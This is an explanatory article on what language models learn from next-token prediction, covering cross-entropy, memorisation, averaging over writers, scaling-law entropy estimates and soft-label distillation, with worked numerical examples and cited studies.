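# What language models learn from next-token prediction on human text

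## What next-token prediction is and what is disputed about it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers first train nearly all large language models by next-token prediction. The model receives the opening of a document that a person wrote and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece the person actually wrote more probable. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it uses trillions of words. People agree on what the procedure is but dispute how much a model can learn from it, because a document contains one word at each position and no record of the words its author might have written instead.

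### One sentence through a training step

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or white space (Raschka, *next token prediction*, an online explainer). The usual way to choose the units is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) works through the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede". On English text, the same procedure yields a vocabulary of some tens of thousands of tokens. Most common words get a token of their own, so "The sky is blue" becomes four tokens.

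The training program lines up the sentence "The sky is blue" with a copy of itself shifted by one position, so its four tokens supply three predictions: "sky" after "The", "is" after "The sky", and "blue" after "The sky is". The text before each predicted token is its context. For the last prediction, the model turns the context "The sky is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Suppose "blue" gets 0.25, "clear" 0.10 and "falling" 0.02, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

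The next token in the document is "blue", so the loss at this position is minus the logarithm of 0.25, or 1.39 using the natural logarithm, as most training code does. If the model had given "blue" a probability of 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6. The calculation doesn't use the probabilities of "clear" and "falling". Formally, the target is a list with a one at "blue" and a zero everywhere else, called a one-hot distribution or a hard label. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows how the general formula reduces, for such a target, to the logarithm of a single probability. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how much each of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, contributed to the loss, and the program shifts each of them slightly. This makes "blue" a little more probable after "The sky is" and slightly lowers the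 combined probability of the other tokens.

Cross-entropy loss is the average of these per-token losses over all the text. Entropy is the part of that loss that no predictor can remove. If writers continued "The sky is" with "blue" half the time and "clear" the other half, the entropy would be 0.69, and no predictor could average a lower loss. If they always wrote "blue", the entropy would be zero. A loss of 0.69 would therefore be the best possible in the first case but mediocre in the second, so a loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the entropy.

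Real training does this for many positions at once. Pythia, a family of openly published research models, trained on 1,024 stretches of 2,048 tokens in each step for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion predictions (Izzo, 2026, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*). Baptista and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens. No one has to label the text, because the next token is the label.

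### Base models, post-training and distillation

Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the limits of this with a programming task. A base model that receives "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" may well continue with working code, since code usually follows such a line. The model would probably not give a useful answer if the same task were phrased as a polite request.

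Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model first on instructions paired with good responses, then by rewarding responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. This changes what the output probabilities mean. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the change with a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A system predicting the next toss is right most often if it always picks heads, so training that rewards correct answers pushes the probability of "heads" towards one, however small the coin's bias. Pretraining, by contrast, aims to match the frequencies in text. The base model is therefore the right one to test when studying what next-token prediction teaches.

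In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger one. They can use either just the tokens the teacher generates or its probabilities for many possible tokens, called soft labels.

### Does one word at a time convey the distribution?

In pretraining, a model given "The sky is" learns from the single word that came next in the text, such as "blue". In distillation, a student model can learn from the probability the teacher gives each candidate word. Ruan, Abudula and colleagues (2024) argue in *NDP* that pretraining is flawed because it treats the word that happened to follow as the only correct one, whereas a person would have several candidates in mind. They argue that a model would learn more from several candidates, and propose replacing the single word with frequencies counted from the training text.

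Ruan and colleagues used the output distributions of a range of large language models as a stand-in for the true statistics of text. Their preliminary finding was that counted frequencies resembled those outputs more closely than one-hot targets did. This is odd because, by their own account, large models are typically pretrained on single next tokens. If the outputs still look like frequencies spread over several words, then the models had already learned from single tokens some of what a one-hot target leaves out.

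The opposing view starts from the fact that contexts recur in text. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary classification, where a photograph has one label. A large body of text may contain "She is excellent at her role as a" many times, followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Each occurrence has a single next word as its hard label, but together the occurrences form a soft label, which weights each word by how often it follows the context. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) also formalises training as soft-label classification in which most of the vocabulary has zero weight in any given context. With unlimited text and a flexible enough model, predicting exactly the frequencies in the text gives the lowest possible loss.

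The argument from repetition is weaker for actual text, because actual text is finite. Izzo notes that a string of 20 or more tokens seldom appears twice, even in a very large corpus, except inside a longer duplicated passage. Pythia's stretches are 2,048 tokens long, so at most about one position in a hundred has a context shorter than 20 tokens. At nearly all the others, the context appears only once, so the counted distribution is the same as the hard label. If exact repetition were the only way to get a distribution from text, Ruan and colleagues would be right about almost every position in the corpus.

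A model can also learn to spread its probability over many tokens because all contexts share the same parameters. An update made for one context also changes the predictions for others that resemble it. Izzo's measurements show this effect in Pythia. The fragment "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in Pythia's training text, so its training label put all the probability on the one word that followed. A program that had only memorised the corpus would do the same. The largest Pythia model gave that word almost no probability and spread its probability about as widely as an even choice among 470 tokens.

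It is less clear whether the spread is right. Izzo sampled contexts of many lengths and frequencies and found that the model's probabilities matched the counted ones almost perfectly for 20% of them. Most of the best matches were a weak test because they were templates and computer code with only one possible continuation. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model did worse the more varied the real continuations were. This counts against the claim that many single words suffice in practice, at least at Pythia's size, which is well below that of current commercial models. The remaining disagreement is therefore about generalisation, meaning how well learning from similar contexts makes up for the continuations that any one context fails to show.

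### Whose distribution?

"The distribution behind the word" can mean three things, and people often take evidence about one of them as evidence about another.

The probability of the next word can mean the probability in one author's head at the moment of writing. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the example of a speaker who has said "what is the next word that I am going to" and whose next word is "say" with probability one half and "swallow" with probability one thirtieth. These probabilities differ slightly from person to person, and no one can observe them, because the author writes the sentence only once.

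It can also mean the probabilities over everyone who might have written this context, which is the target of pretraining. Baptista and colleagues define that target by all the text that exists on Earth. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) explains why the target cannot be any one speaker's distribution. The data doesn't include the speaker's beliefs, so a model can at best match an average over speakers with different beliefs. Suppose half the people who might write "On Saturdays the children play" are British and write "football" next 90% of the time, while the other half are American and do so 10% of the time. The average probability of "football" is 0.5, which matches neither group. If the spelling earlier in the document makes the author 90% likely to be British, the best prediction rises to 0.82. As the context reveals more about the author, the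 population's distribution moves closer to the author's own, though it may never match it.

The third meaning is the distribution of answers that people give when asked to guess the next word. Psychologists call this a cloze test, and its results are easily mistaken for either of the other two. In *Cloze but no cigar*, Smith and Levy (2011) had 134 students continue 300 four-word sentence openings and compared the answers with a trillion words of web text. After "In the winter and", "spring" came next on the web 66% of the time and "summer" 4.2%, while the students gave "spring" 40% of the time and "summer" 32%. Across the openings, the students' answers were more evenly spread than real usage and favoured familiar words and words associated with the opening. The artificial task may explain part of this, but in a second experiment the cloze answers predicted the reading times of 38 other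 students better than the web frequencies did, which suggests that readers' real expectations share some of the same distortions.

Cloze figures are also coarse. Nair and Oh (2026) observe in *Clozing the Gap* that each participant gives one unhurried answer and that a context typically collects fewer than 100 answers, so a word with a probability of one in a thousand will usually not appear. Turning the answers into probabilities also requires assuming that all participants draw from the same distribution, as Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) explain in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*.

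Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found that a Pythia model gives a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people supply in a cloze test. They read the gap as miscalibration. They may be right, but the students in Smith and Levy's study departed from written usage by comparable margins, and the model was trained on written usage. Showing that the model predicts text poorly would require comparing its probabilities with text, not just with cloze responses.

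### What else a good predictor has to learn

Another question is what a model must learn to predict well. CSET points out that anyone guessing the next line of a mathematics textbook or an interview with a historian would do better with some knowledge of mathematics or history. Raschka notes that the right verb ending can depend on a noun much earlier in the sentence, and that the next token of a program can depend on the names of its variables. In an early experiment, in 2017, OpenAI trained a model only to predict product reviews one character at a time. Its researchers then found that part of the model was very good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, though it had received no labels for that task.

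The football example suggests that a language model might learn something more ambitious, a model of the writer. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical encyclopedia written by a committee whose members hold conflicting beliefs, with each article written by a single member. A model that ignored authorship would mix incompatible claims within an article. To predict well, a model has to infer from the opening what kind of author wrote the article and continue accordingly.

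How much models learn this way is disputed. The loss rewards a model for assigning high probability to what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Wagner and Abend report that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. In *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, Beren (2025) expects models to get closer to the truth as they predict better, but only up to a point, after which further gains come from modelling people's errors more finely. If an ability would help prediction, that is a reason to look for it in a model, but it does not establish that training produced it.

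### The order of the tests

The tests build on one another. Researchers can work out mathematically which predictions minimize the loss when the training text shows only one next word for each context. By training models with and without a teacher model's probabilities, they can measure how much seeing the other plausible next words would have helped. They can then compare a model's next-word probabilities with people's, and go on to whole answers, long passages and rare text, where small errors can accumulate. They can use tests of grammar and factual knowledge to study what underlies the probabilities, and harder tests to check whether a model tracks the situation a text describes, infers who is writing, and predicts better than people do. They also need to weigh those results against what models learn poorly from next-token prediction. Since nearly every model in public use has gone through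 post-training, anyone who credits an ability to pretraining has to check that the base model already had it.

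## What the training loss rewards when each context shows only one word

With enough text, a model gets the lowest cross-entropy loss by matching the frequencies with which words follow each context. This follows from splitting the average loss into two parts, which also shows how much the loss increases when a model assigns too much probability to the most likely word.

### Why the minimum lies at the true frequencies

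Suppose that "milk" follows "She takes her coffee with" 60% of the time, "sugar" 30% and "cream" 10%. Call these true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q. Each time the context occurs, the model pays −log q for the word the author wrote, so over many occurrences its average loss is

−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where the sum runs over all words w. Adding and subtracting Σ p(w) log p(w) splits this into two parts:

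average loss = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)].

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which doesn't depend on q. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, so the negative of the divergence, Σ p(w) log [q(w)/p(w)], is at most Σ [q(w) − p(w)], which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if q equals p for every word, so the loss is lowest there.

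The coffee example gives these figures, in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural:

| Prediction for milk, sugar, cream | Average loss | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 0 |
| one third each | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.262 | 0.364 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.854 | 0.956 |

A model that ranks "milk" first guesses the right word 60% of the time, whether it gives "milk" a probability of 0.6 or 0.98. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the two predictions, but the loss is more than twice as high at 0.98. Both overconfident predictions have a higher loss than an even split among the three words.

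The same result appears in the individual training steps, though none of them involves the true frequencies. With softmax, each step raises a word's score in proportion to one minus its probability if the author wrote that word, and lowers it in proportion to its probability otherwise. Suppose "milk" follows a context six times in ten. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, ten typical occurrences bring six upward pushes of 0.1 and four downward pushes of 0.9. The net push is −3, so training lowers the probability of "milk" even though it is the most likely word. At 0.6, the pushes cancel, because six upward pushes of 0.4 equal four downward pushes of 0.6.

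Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, apply the same split to a whole body of text by averaging both parts over contexts. They also point out that a model can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, without having a low loss. A model that ignored the context and always predicted each word's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Its excess loss would come entirely from failing to use the information in the context.

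Real base models seem to fall short in much the same way. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities of 45 public models without looking at the context. The simplest correction, which adjusted only the probability of each model's top token, lowered the loss on new text by less than 0.05% for every model, and more flexible corrections lowered it by less than 0.34%. These corrections can miss some miscalibration, but the small gains suggest that the models lose more by failing to use information than by general over- or underconfidence.

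### Why memorising the training text doesn't win

The derivation assumes that the same context comes up many times, but most long contexts occur only once. A model with unlimited storage could memorise the training text, give every observed word a probability of 1, and reach a training loss of almost zero. That is lower than the loss it would get by learning the distribution. *Scaling Laws for Code*, discussed below, treats such memorisation as a reason to expect a loss floor near zero.

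Developers therefore also measure held-out loss, the loss on text the model did not train on. Suppose the coffee context appeared once in a memoriser's training data, and the model now assigns probability 0.98 to the word that followed and 0.01 to each of the other two. Its training loss there is 0.02. When a new author writes the same context, the chance that the new word matches the old one is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, and the memoriser's expected loss is 2.50. Predicting the true frequencies would give an expected loss of 0.898, and an even split would give 1.099. A pure memoriser has no stored answer for contexts that were not in its training data.

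Held-out loss is only a measurement, and training never uses it directly. A large model avoids becoming a memoriser partly because pretraining usually makes a single pass over the data, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) describes as the standard case. In a single pass, the model predicts each token before training on it, so each training loss is in effect a held-out loss, and on average the resulting update moves the model towards better predictions on new text. Passages that many documents repeat are an exception, because the model trains on them more than once.

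Storage is the other constraint. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the model has room for about a tenth of a bit per token. Recording which token came next takes around two bits, even when the best current predictions narrow it down. The exact capacity depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a model learning random labels, and a lower capacity would make memorising even harder. When Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, models memorised until their capacity was full, after which memorisation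 of particular texts fell and generalisation began.

Models still do some memorising. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) found that longer contexts lowered both training and held-out loss on a collection of simple stories, but lowered training loss more. Longer contexts carry more useful information and also make each training example easier to single out. They also prove an upper bound on the expected gap between the two losses. The bound grows with how much information the trained model holds about its training set and shrinks as the number of training tokens rises, which agrees with the storage argument.

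The text that models write supports the same conclusion. According to *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), most sequences of five or more words in the output of several small models appeared nowhere in their training text. But the models' sequences of fewer than six words were more likely to appear in the training text than those in human text from the test set.

### How one-off contexts pool their evidence

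A model that can't store every continuation has to use the same parameters for many contexts. Take ten sentence openings that each occur once, such as "He has his coffee with" and "My aunt drinks her coffee with". Six continue with "milk", three with "sugar" and one with "cream". A table of counts would assign probability 1 to the word that followed each opening. A model that responds to all ten openings in nearly the same way gets its lowest loss on them by predicting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, just as it would for a single context that occurred ten times. It could lower its loss on these sentences further by learning to tell them apart, but that would use capacity and would not help with an eleventh.

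Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) put this argument in mathematical form in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*. They first explain that counting fails because there are too many possible contexts. Vocabularies have between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, and even 30,000 tokens allow 27 trillion different three-token contexts, more than the whole Llama 3 training set could cover. They note that without some assumption about how contexts resemble each other, no method learns at a faster rate than counting, not even training a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

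Their model of text makes two assumptions of this kind. Each word has an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. A smooth function turns the embeddings of recent words into probabilities, so similar contexts get similar predictions. Part of this function is the same for all documents. "Yesterday, the weather was" is followed by "nice" or "bad" rather than "cat" in any document, so every document provides evidence about this shared part. The other part varies with the document's topic or situation, and the model must infer it from the text so far. If the text says that friends have met in a bar, the words after "ordered a" probably name a drink.

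Kong and colleagues prove a limit on how far a transformer's predictions can be from the true probabilities when it minimises cross-entropy on text generated this way. They acknowledge that real text differs from their model of it, because most words in a real context are less probable than their model allows any word to be. The proof shows that pooling can work when language has the right structure, but it can't show that a trained model groups contexts correctly. A model that treated tea like coffee, for example, would give "cream" too high a probability in sentences about tea until it had seen enough of them to separate the two.

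Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points, each linked to about 13 others. At every step the walk moves to one of the linked points, all equally likely, so the true probabilities are known, but the model sees only the point chosen. As the training data grew, the part of the loss above the fitted floor shrank roughly in proportion to the data raised to the power −0.75. Ten times as much data cut it by a factor of about 5.6, compared with about 3.2 for a similarly small transformer trained on real text. On the random walks, counting moves would have cut it tenfold, but counting works only where contexts recur. Distillation on full distributions can reduce the noise of one-word targets, but the models in these experiments improved steadily without it.

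### An average over possible writers

As a formula, the average over possible writers that pretraining aims at is

P(next word | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next word | writer, text).

By Bayes' rule, the weight P(writer | text) is proportional to the amount of text that kind of writer contributes to the corpus, times the probability that such a writer would produce the text so far. The document-specific part of Kong and colleagues' model works the same way, with a hidden situation in place of a writer.

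In the football example we assumed the odds on the author's nationality, but we can calculate them with Bayes' rule. Suppose again that half of the writers are British and half American. The British writers spell "colour" with a "u" 95% of the time and the Americans 5%. Later in the text, "we took the" is followed by either "lift" or "elevator". British writers choose "lift" 80% of the time and Americans 5%.

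Without any clue to the writer's nationality, the best probability for "lift" is the average across writers, 0.425. If "colour" appeared earlier, the probability that the writer is British rises to 0.95, and the best prediction for "lift" becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.76. If "color" appeared instead, the best prediction is about 0.09. A model that ignores spelling has an average loss of 0.68 nats at this position. A model that uses it correctly has a loss of 0.42, and one given the writer's nationality would have a loss of 0.35. The spelling clue therefore gives about four fifths of the reduction in loss that certainty would give, although the training data doesn't label writers by nationality.

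A model that averages over British and American English can still write consistently in one of them, because it generates one word at a time and each word becomes evidence for the next prediction. Once it has written "colour", it should lean towards "lift" rather than "elevator".

The weights in this average depend on the corpus rather than the population, so a prolific forum user counts for more than someone who seldom writes. A developer who filters web pages for educational quality shifts the average towards people who write textbooks and lessons. Comparing a model with "people" therefore requires asking which people wrote its training text.

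### From single tokens to long passages

A model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the context and predicting again, so small errors might build up. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. The loss for a whole document therefore also splits into an entropy and a divergence, and a model with no excess loss per token would write documents exactly as often as they occur in the training distribution.

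Real models have some excess loss. A standard inequality limits how well any test that sees k consecutive tokens can tell such a model's text from real text. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real continuations of the same openings. This advantage is at most √(kε/2), where ε is the excess loss per token in nats. If ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.1 for one token and 0.71 for 50. For 100 tokens it is 1, which is the largest possible advantage.

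*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a stronger result for tests of limited size. The result assumes a fixed window of k tokens, a maximum size and running time for the test, and a tolerated advantage ε. Minimising next-token loss at each of just two neighbouring model sizes then yields, with probability at least 0.9, a model that no such test can distinguish from the training distribution with an advantage above ε. The required model size grows as a polynomial in k, 1/ε and the size of the test, and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

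The proof turns a successful test into a better predictor. Suppose some test flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, with advantage α. Making the flagged continuations less probable lowers the model's loss by at least α²/4k per token, and Cao and Vempala show how to build a slightly larger network that contains the test and makes this adjustment. If a slightly larger network, trained to its own minimum, can't lower the loss by ε²/4k, then no test within the size limit has an advantage above ε. For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, that threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. The loss can fall by the threshold only a limited number of times, so for most sizes in a long enough range, the next step up brings a smaller improvement. A size chosen at random from that range will probably meet the condition. The proof doesn't require knowing what the test is, so the result covers grammar, arithmetic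 and any other property that a small program can check.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The theorem is about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward, whereas most current models are transformers.
- Training must reach the lowest loss possible at the given size, which ordinary training methods don't guarantee.
- The loss in question is the expected loss over the training distribution. Cao and Vempala leave open how much text a model would need to get there.
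- The network's running time may grow exponentially with k.

They expect the last of these to be unavoidable for some texts. If a document gives a large number followed by its prime factors, a small program can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is believed to take impractically long. A fast model would fail that test however long it trained. The theorem is therefore compatible with the failures of next-token training that other researchers have found on path-finding and planning tasks. It also guarantees only that the model's text resembles the training text, so if 5% of the sums in the training text are wrong, a model that matches it gets about 5% wrong too.

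### What a low average leaves open

All these results concern averages over contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs, so a rare context has a tiny weight. Suppose one position in a million belongs to some unusual kind of text, and the model gives the correct word there a probability of one in a million. Its loss at those positions is 13.8 nats, but they add only 0.000014 nats to the average. If the average excess loss is 0.01 nats and a kind of text makes up one part in 100,000 of the corpus, the excess on that text could be as high as 1,000 nats per token. The training loss sets no limit on how badly the model predicts in contexts that never occur in the training distribution. A model could in principle detect that a text was unlike anything in its corpus and predict nonsense from there on, with almost no increase in its training loss.

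This objection is mathematically correct, and Cao and Vempala's theorem doesn't resolve it, because the theorem also averages over openings from the training distribution. Any answer has to come from pooling. A model that uses the same parameters for rare and common text will usually apply some of what it learned from common text to rare text, and learning a special response to rare text would take capacity while barely reducing the training loss.

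Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models that had the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and usually the order of the data. The models disagreed with one another more on chess games, folk tunes in letter notation, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times as much. Since they all minimised the same loss on the same corpus, this suggests that the loss constrains predictions less on these kinds of text. Disagreement shrank as models grew. But it is only an indirect sign of error, because models can agree and all be wrong, so the size of the problem has to be estimated by measuring errors on rare text.

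### How low can the loss go?

If researchers knew the entropy of text, they could subtract it from a model's loss and read off the model's average distance from the true distribution. They estimate it from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many models of different sizes. The best-known one, the Chinchilla law, has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeats the usual reading, which goes back to the law's authors, that E is the entropy of natural text.

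Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the formula to the original Chinchilla data and got an E of 1.82 nats per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, their fit predicts a loss of about 1.97. By this estimate, 92% of the loss is unpredictability in the text, and the model's average divergence from the true distribution is 0.16 nats. But E is extrapolated to a model that nobody can train, so this split is no more reliable than that extrapolation.

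Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generating process to calculate it from. The estimate certainly depends on how much context the predictor gets. In their experiments with small transformers on educational web pages, the fitted floor on the loss was 3.18 nats per token with 50 tokens of context and 2.80 with 100, though they used somewhat different fitting methods for the two. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) found that several kinds of model agreed on how fast the loss falls as the context lengthens, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text. Nobody knows where the decline ends, because estimates of the entropy of text converge extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes.

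Some of the loss that looks irreducible therefore comes only from missing context. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the floor into a resolvable part, which better context could remove, and a subjective part, which no context could remove. Adding parameters or training data changes neither part. In the spelling example, knowing the writer's nationality would resolve some of the uncertainty about "lift", but some would remain if the writer were British and used both words.

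The choice of formula matters even more. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several rivals to the Chinchilla law. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on computer code. The Chinchilla law gave a floor of 0.22 nats per token, and a rival called Farseer gave 0.0000008. The paper defends the Farseer figure by arguing that nearly every context of 4,095 tokens in a finite corpus is unique, so the next token is fully determined. This is the memoriser's argument again, and it describes the lowest possible training loss, but the paper measured its losses on a private codebase checked for overlap with the training data. Even if a context appears only once in the training corpus, a programmer could still continue it in several ways.

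The most recent estimate, by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, uses web text collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that models had already trained on it. They fitted a single floor to five families of public models and got 0.317 nats per byte (about 1.5 nats per token at Pythia's average token length), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The fit alone allowed values up to 0.352, but the floor can't be higher than a loss that a model has already achieved on the text, so they capped the range at the best model's loss. That model is 0.016 nats per byte above the floor at the central estimate, 0.074 above it at the low end of the range, and at the floor at the high end. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results.

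## How much a full distribution adds to a single observed word

Training on the probability of every word an author might have written would push a model towards the same predictions as training on only the chosen word, but with less noise. Experiments can measure the effect of this noise, but rarely in isolation, because the probabilities usually come from another language model, whose knowledge and mistakes also affect the results.

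### The same push on average

Suppose again that "sugar" follows "She takes her coffee with" 30% of the time, and that the model gives it a probability of q. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of "sugar" is q − t, where t is the training target. If the model is trained on the full distribution, t is 0.3 every time. If it is trained on observed words, t is 1 when the next word is "sugar" and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.3. The average gradient is therefore q − 0.3 either way, and the same reasoning applies to every other word. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues prove in the Samsung study *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) that the average gradient is the same for any way of sampling the target whose average equals the full distribution.

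Each single target is very noisy, however. For a word with a probability of 0.3, the target's standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46, which is larger than the probability itself. Averaging twelve independent draws reduces the noise to 0.13, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,100 draws. The noise is lower in contexts where the next word is more predictable. The standard deviation is 0.10 for a word with a probability of 0.99 and zero for a word that always follows.

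Training averages much of this noise away. One training step of Pythia combines the gradients from about two million positions, many of which call for similar predictions. Full distributions would remove only the noise that comes from the author's choice among possible words. Some noise would remain because each step would still contain a random selection of documents.

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) compares learning from single outcomes with learning from a teacher's predictions in generalized linear models, a family of simple statistical models that includes logistic regression. The student has fewer input variables than the teacher, and the teacher is as good as its own variables allow. The paper proves that the student ends up with the same parameters either way. With the teacher's predictions, its parameters vary less around that end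 point after a given number of steps. This advantage grows with the variance of the outcome and vanishes if the outcome is certain. Language models are far more complicated, but the result suggests that training on a teacher's full distribution should speed up learning, mostly in contexts where many words fit, and that the advantage should fade as training continues.

### Soft labels and the quality of the teacher

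Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised distillation from soft labels in 2015. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) summarises their explanation as "dark knowledge", meaning information in the relative probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a teacher model is given a photograph of a dog and assigns a probability of 0.05 to "wolf" and 0.00001 to "bus". A student model can learn from these probabilities that dogs look more like wolves than like buses, information that the label "dog" alone doesn't contain.

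Menon and colleagues gave a statistical explanation in 2021. As *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) describes it, a training loss computed from the true label probabilities has lower variance than one computed from single labels. A teacher helps to the extent that it estimates those probabilities well. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good estimates, since an overconfident teacher can be as accurate as a well-calibrated one.

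Using a teacher therefore replaces noise with bias, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains in its review of the same work. Suppose the teacher gives "sugar" a probability of 0.35 instead of the true 0.3. Its squared error is 0.0025, while a single observed word has an expected squared error of 0.21, which is 84 times as large. If the student sees the context once, the teacher's label is far better. But the teacher makes the same error every time, while the noise in observed words averages out. After 84 occurrences of the context, or of contexts that the student treats alike, the average of the observed words is as close to the truth as the teacher's label, and with more occurrences it is closer.

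### What a teacher's probabilities were worth at Samsung

Anshumann and colleagues trained student models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, using a well-trained teacher with 3 billion parameters. A student that learned from the observed words reached a loss of 2.81. One that learned from the teacher's full distribution at every position reached 2.75, which means it gave the actual next token a probability about 6% higher on average. Other students learned from only part of the teacher's distribution, either tokens drawn from it at random and weighted by how often each came up, or just its most likely tokens.

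| Distinct tokens per position | Loss with random draws | Loss with the likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (draws) or 3 (likeliest) | 2.77 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 2.96 |
| 12 | 2.75 | 2.87 |
| 57 (draws) or 50 (likeliest) | 2.74 | 2.80 |

Random draws that produced an average of 2.4 distinct tokens closed two thirds of the gap between observed words and the full distribution, and draws that produced 12 closed all of it. The number of draws was higher than the number of distinct tokens, because a probable token comes up repeatedly. Anshumann and colleagues drew 50 times at each position, which apparently yielded about 12 distinct tokens. For a word with a probability of 0.3, the estimate from 50 draws has a standard deviation of 0.065, half that from 12 draws. The experiment therefore shows that a short list of sampled tokens can replace the full distribution, but not that 12 draws are enough.

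The advantage shrank with more training, as the theory predicts. After 100 billion tokens, all three kinds of 300-million-parameter student had a loss of 2.48. But both distilled students averaged 46.2 on four tests of language understanding, compared with 45.0 for the student trained on observed words. The distilled students also matched the teacher's next token slightly more often.

With a student ten times as large, a small difference in loss remained after 100 billion tokens. The loss was 2.37 with observed words and 2.34 with full distributions. That student was trained on a tenth as much text relative to its size, so it had less chance to average out the noise. It also had a different teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

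Soft labels also have to match the text the student is learning to predict. When Anshumann and colleagues used the same Llama 3 model to teach a 300-million-parameter student on educational web pages, distillation lowered the loss by only 0.01. After they trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of those pages, distillation lowered the loss by 0.03. The original teacher's distribution reflected a different mixture of writers from the one the student had to fit.

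### Why the likeliest tokens alone do harm

Students that learned only from the teacher's 3, 5 or 12 most likely tokens did worse than students trained without a teacher. In the coffee example, keeping the two most likely words would leave "milk" with 0.6 and "sugar" with 0.3. The loss is then lowest when the student gives them 0.67 and 0.33 and gives "cream" nothing. The same distortion occurs every time the context appears, so further training doesn't average it out. The student learns to give too much probability to common words and too little to rare ones.

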